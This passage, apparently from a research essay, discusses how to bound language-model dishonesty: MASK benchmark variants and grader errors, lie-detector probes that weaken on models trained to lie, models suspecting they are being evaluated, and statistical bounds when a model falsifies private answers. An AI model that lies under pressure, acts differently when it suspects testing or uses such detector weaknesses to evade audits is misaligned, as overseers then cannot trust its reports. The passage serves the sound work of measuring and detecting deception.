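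Later benchmarks also differ on whether false statements made during role-play count as lies. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* uses MASK-Rectified, a version of MASK that doesn't count a false statement as a lie if the model is obviously and knowingly playing a role. The card reports dishonesty rates of 0.67 per cent for Grok 4.5 and 1.90 per cent for Grok 4.6. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a model's *default belief* as the position its ordinary assistant persona takes consistently in five neutral samples, and counts contradicting that belief as lying even when the model is playing a character. Results also depend on the choice of models and prompts. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises a study based on MASK's design in which about 83 per cent yielded to pressure.

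A low rate of lying can also mean that the model has stopped working properly. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) tests training methods meant to reduce lying. It treats the majority of three neutral answers as the model's belief and drops items with no majority. One method gave the reasoning model QwQ a low rate of lying on the MASK items, but 32 per cent of its reasoning under pressure never finished, and about 10 per cent of its replies answered a question it had made up.

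The graders also make mistakes. Smith and colleagues had another model read whole MASK transcripts and judge whether they contained a lie. This model often disagreed with MASK's labels, and frequently found lies in responses that MASK had labelled honest. MASK checks each response against a single proposition, so it can miss a reply that misleads about something else. Smith and colleagues consider this less serious for comparing models than for identifying particular lies.

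Errors can also build up over several grading steps. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) tests Jev, a model trained to make calibrated judgements, on statements from the small model Gemma-2-2B. After seeing five neutral answers, Jev gave a single score for whether a statement was deceptive. On factual items, this method reached an F1 score of 0.978, a measure that penalises both missed lies and false alarms. When Jev instead followed a multi-step procedure like MASK's, F1 fell to 0.780 because abstentions and labelling errors accumulated.

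Rates from any of these tests may not carry over to ordinary use, because a model may suspect that it is being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases.

### Probes as a second channel

A probe is an appealing second source of evidence about a model's beliefs because it doesn't rely on the model's own account of them. But the evidence that probes are accurate has weakened. A well-known probe from Apollo Research reportedly caught at least 96 per cent of lies while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest replies. Cooney and colleagues found that the released code set the cut-off from scores for individual tokens, although the method described in the paper scores whole replies. When they corrected this,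 the probe caught 73.2 per cent of lies.

Those were prompted lies. On the 13 models trained to lie, the same kind of probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.52. If it still flagged 1 per cent of honest replies, it would have caught only about 5 per cent of the lies. The paper's own probe, which reads the activations when the model answers the question "did you lie?", had a balanced accuracy of 0.65, so it would have caught about 31 per cent at the same false-alarm rate.

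The difference matters a great deal for the bounds. Suppose a probe flags 2 per cent of a model's statements as lies and wrongly flags at most 1 per cent of honest ones. The formula for calibration constants then gives:

| Share of lies the probe catches | Share of statements that are lies |
|---|---|
| At least 73.2% | 1.0% to 2.7% |
| At least 5% | 1.0% to 40% |

The lower bound is the same in both rows because it depends only on the false-alarm rate. A weak probe can still support a finding that a model lies at least occasionally, but not a finding that it rarely lies.

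Cooney and colleagues similarly distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The weak hope is that they will be one useful tool among several in an audit. The strong hope is that they will justify claims such as "this model does not believe it has a certain goal", with at least 95 per cent probability. Cooney and colleagues consider the weak hope plausible and the strong one far out of reach. Across 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, all four of their detectors improved with the capability of the model under test, but only on prompted lies. On the large model GLM 5.1, the best detector that didn't read the model's written reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.91. None of the tests involved a model trained to evade the detector.

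### When some private answers are false

Neutral questioning assumes that the model answers honestly in private. The auditor can relax this by supposing that up to a share *e* of the private answers are false, without knowing which. Chen and colleagues trace bounds for such corrupted data to a 1995 paper by the economists Joel Horowitz and Charles Manski. If the model says it believes a share *w* of the statements, and *θ* is the share it really believes,

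max(0, *w* − *e*) ≤ *θ* ≤ min(1, *w* + *e*)

Suppose a model says it believes 60 per cent of 200 statements, and up to 10 per cent of its answers are deliberately false. Then it believes between 50 and 70 per cent of them. If it had refused to answer 10 per cent of the questions instead, the range would be only 10 points wide. False answers widen the range twice as much because the auditor can see which answers are missing but not which are false.

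If the false answers have nothing to do with what the model believes, the range narrows to between 56 and 67 per cent:

(*w* − *e*) / (1 − *e*) ≤ *θ* ≤ *w* / (1 − *e*)

This may suit accidental errors, but a model that is hiding something chooses which answers to falsify, so the wider range is right for deliberate distortion. If the auditor is confident that the model would deny beliefs it has but never claim beliefs it lacks, the range is 60 to 70 per cent.

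The same reasoning bounds an average credence. Suppose half of the private reports are 0.9 and half are 0.3, for an average of 0.60. If a tenth of all the reports may be false, the actual average could be as low as 0.51, which happens if the false reports are all 0.9s and the actual credences behind them are 0. It could be as high as 0.67, if the false reports are all 0.3s and the actual credences are 1.

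The value of *e* has to come from outside the audit, and assuming a small value isn't automatically safe. *Partial Identification of Binary Choice Models with Misreported Outcomes* (Mondal and Wang, 2024) cites a study of American surveys in which the probability of misreporting participation in a food stamp programme ranged from 23 to 50 per cent. An auditor who can't defend a particular value can report how large *e* would have to be to overturn the conclusion. In the example, once *e* reaches 10 per cent, the auditor can no longer conclude that the model believes more than half of the statements.

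The same formula covers grading errors. On 150 validation examples, MASK's automated labels agreed with Ren and colleagues' labels 86.4 per cent of the time, so *e* is about 0.136. Allowing for this, Grok 2's range becomes 49.4 to 99.4 per cent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's becomes 13.0 to 66.0 per cent, so the two now overlap. The ranking holds in the worst case for either the unclear examples or the grading errors alone, but not for both together. It would still hold if the grader made similar mistakes for both models, which is plausible but needs checking.

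A conclusion that a rate is above or below a threshold is more secure when the difference is large. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* quotes xAI's 2025 criterion for releasing a model, which was a MASK dishonesty rate below one in two. The LessWrong version of the post adds that xAI soon released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a rate of 71.9 per cent. Even if 13.6 per cent of the labels were wrong and every error overstated the model's dishonesty, the true rate would be 58.3 per cent, still above the limit.

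### Varying the evidence or the pressure

Mondal and Wang show how to bound misreporting without choosing *e* in advance. They use an *instrument*, something that changes either the truth or people's tendency to misreport it, but not both.

Suppose a model inspects photographs of bridges and reports whether each is safe. It calls 20 per cent of bridges unsafe when the photographs show slight damage, 50 per cent when the damage is moderate and 80 per cent when it is severe. The auditor assumes that the damage changes what the model believes but not how often it misreports a given belief, and that the misreporting rates for the two beliefs, "safe" and "unsafe", add up to at most 100 per cent. The model then reports "unsafe" for at most 20 per cent of the bridges it believes are safe, because otherwise it would have called more than 20 per cent of the slightly damaged bridges unsafe. Likewise,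 it reports "safe" for at most 20 per cent of the bridges it believes are unsafe.

If *p* is the share of reports that say "unsafe" at one level of damage, and *p*ₘᵢₙ and *p*ₘₐₓ are the lowest and highest such shares, the model really believes that a bridge is unsafe in a share of cases between

(*p* − *p*ₘᵢₙ) / (1 − *p*ₘᵢₙ) and *p* / *p*ₘₐₓ

For moderate damage, this gives 37.5 to 62.5 per cent. The main assumption is doubtful for a model with something to hide, because such a model may lie more readily when the damage is severe.

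The other kind of instrument changes the tendency to misreport but not the truth. In surveys, this might be the interview style, since people tend to answer more truthfully in person than by email. MASK's pressure prompts work similarly, provided that they change the model's reports but not its beliefs.

### False accusations

Even a good test will flag some honest statements as dishonest if the auditor runs it often enough. With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent and independent errors, an audit of 100 honest statements has a 63 per cent chance of flagging at least one.

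Suppose an auditor checks 1,000 statements, 20 of which are lies, using a probe that catches 73.2 per cent of lies. It will flag about 15 lies and 10 honest statements, so two in five flags are false. If the probe catches only 5 per cent of lies, it will flag one lie and the same 10 honest statements.

Comparing intervals has the same problem. If the interval for a word covers 95 per cent of the model's honest uses, and the interval for a private answer also covers the credence 95 per cent of the time, up to 10 per cent of honest statements can come out as incompatible. In the example of 100 statements, 25 per cent were incompatible. Allowing for false alarms, the share that are really mismatched is at least

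(0.25 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10) = 0.17

before any allowance for sampling error. The auditor can report this figure without being able to say which of the 25 statements are mismatched.

MASK's consistency check can also lead to false accusations of lying. A model with no opinion that answers "yes" half the time will give three identical answers a quarter of the time. If it then takes a definite position under pressure, that position will contradict its apparent belief in half of those cases. MASK would therefore record a lie on one in eight such propositions, although the two related questions it uses for yes-or-no propositions should prevent some of these errors.

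An auditor who wants to identify particular statements as lies needs a stricter test. The simplest way to keep the chance of any false accusation among 1,000 statements below 5 per cent is to divide 0.05 by 1,000, which allows a false-alarm rate of 0.00005 per statement. Demonstrating a rate that low would take about 60,000 honest statements with no false alarms.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less demanding because it limits the expected share of accusations that are false. For each statement, the auditor calculates a *p*-value, the probability that an honest statement would look at least as suspicious. With 1,000 statements and a limit of 10 per cent, the auditor can accuse the 20 most suspicious if all their *p*-values are at most 20 × 0.10 / 1,000 = 0.002. The standard guarantee requires independent tests or certain kinds of positive dependence, and an auditor can't assume either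 when all the statements come from one model.

Repeating the same test on the flagged statements will reproduce any error caused by a wrong rounding rule or a badly placed cut-off, so a different method is more useful. Suppose the auditor follows up the 25 statements that the stronger probe flagged with neutral questions that catch 80 per cent of lies and wrongly flag 5 per cent of honest statements. If the errors of the two methods are unrelated, the questions will flag about 12 of the 15 lies and, on average, 0.5 of the 10 honest statements.
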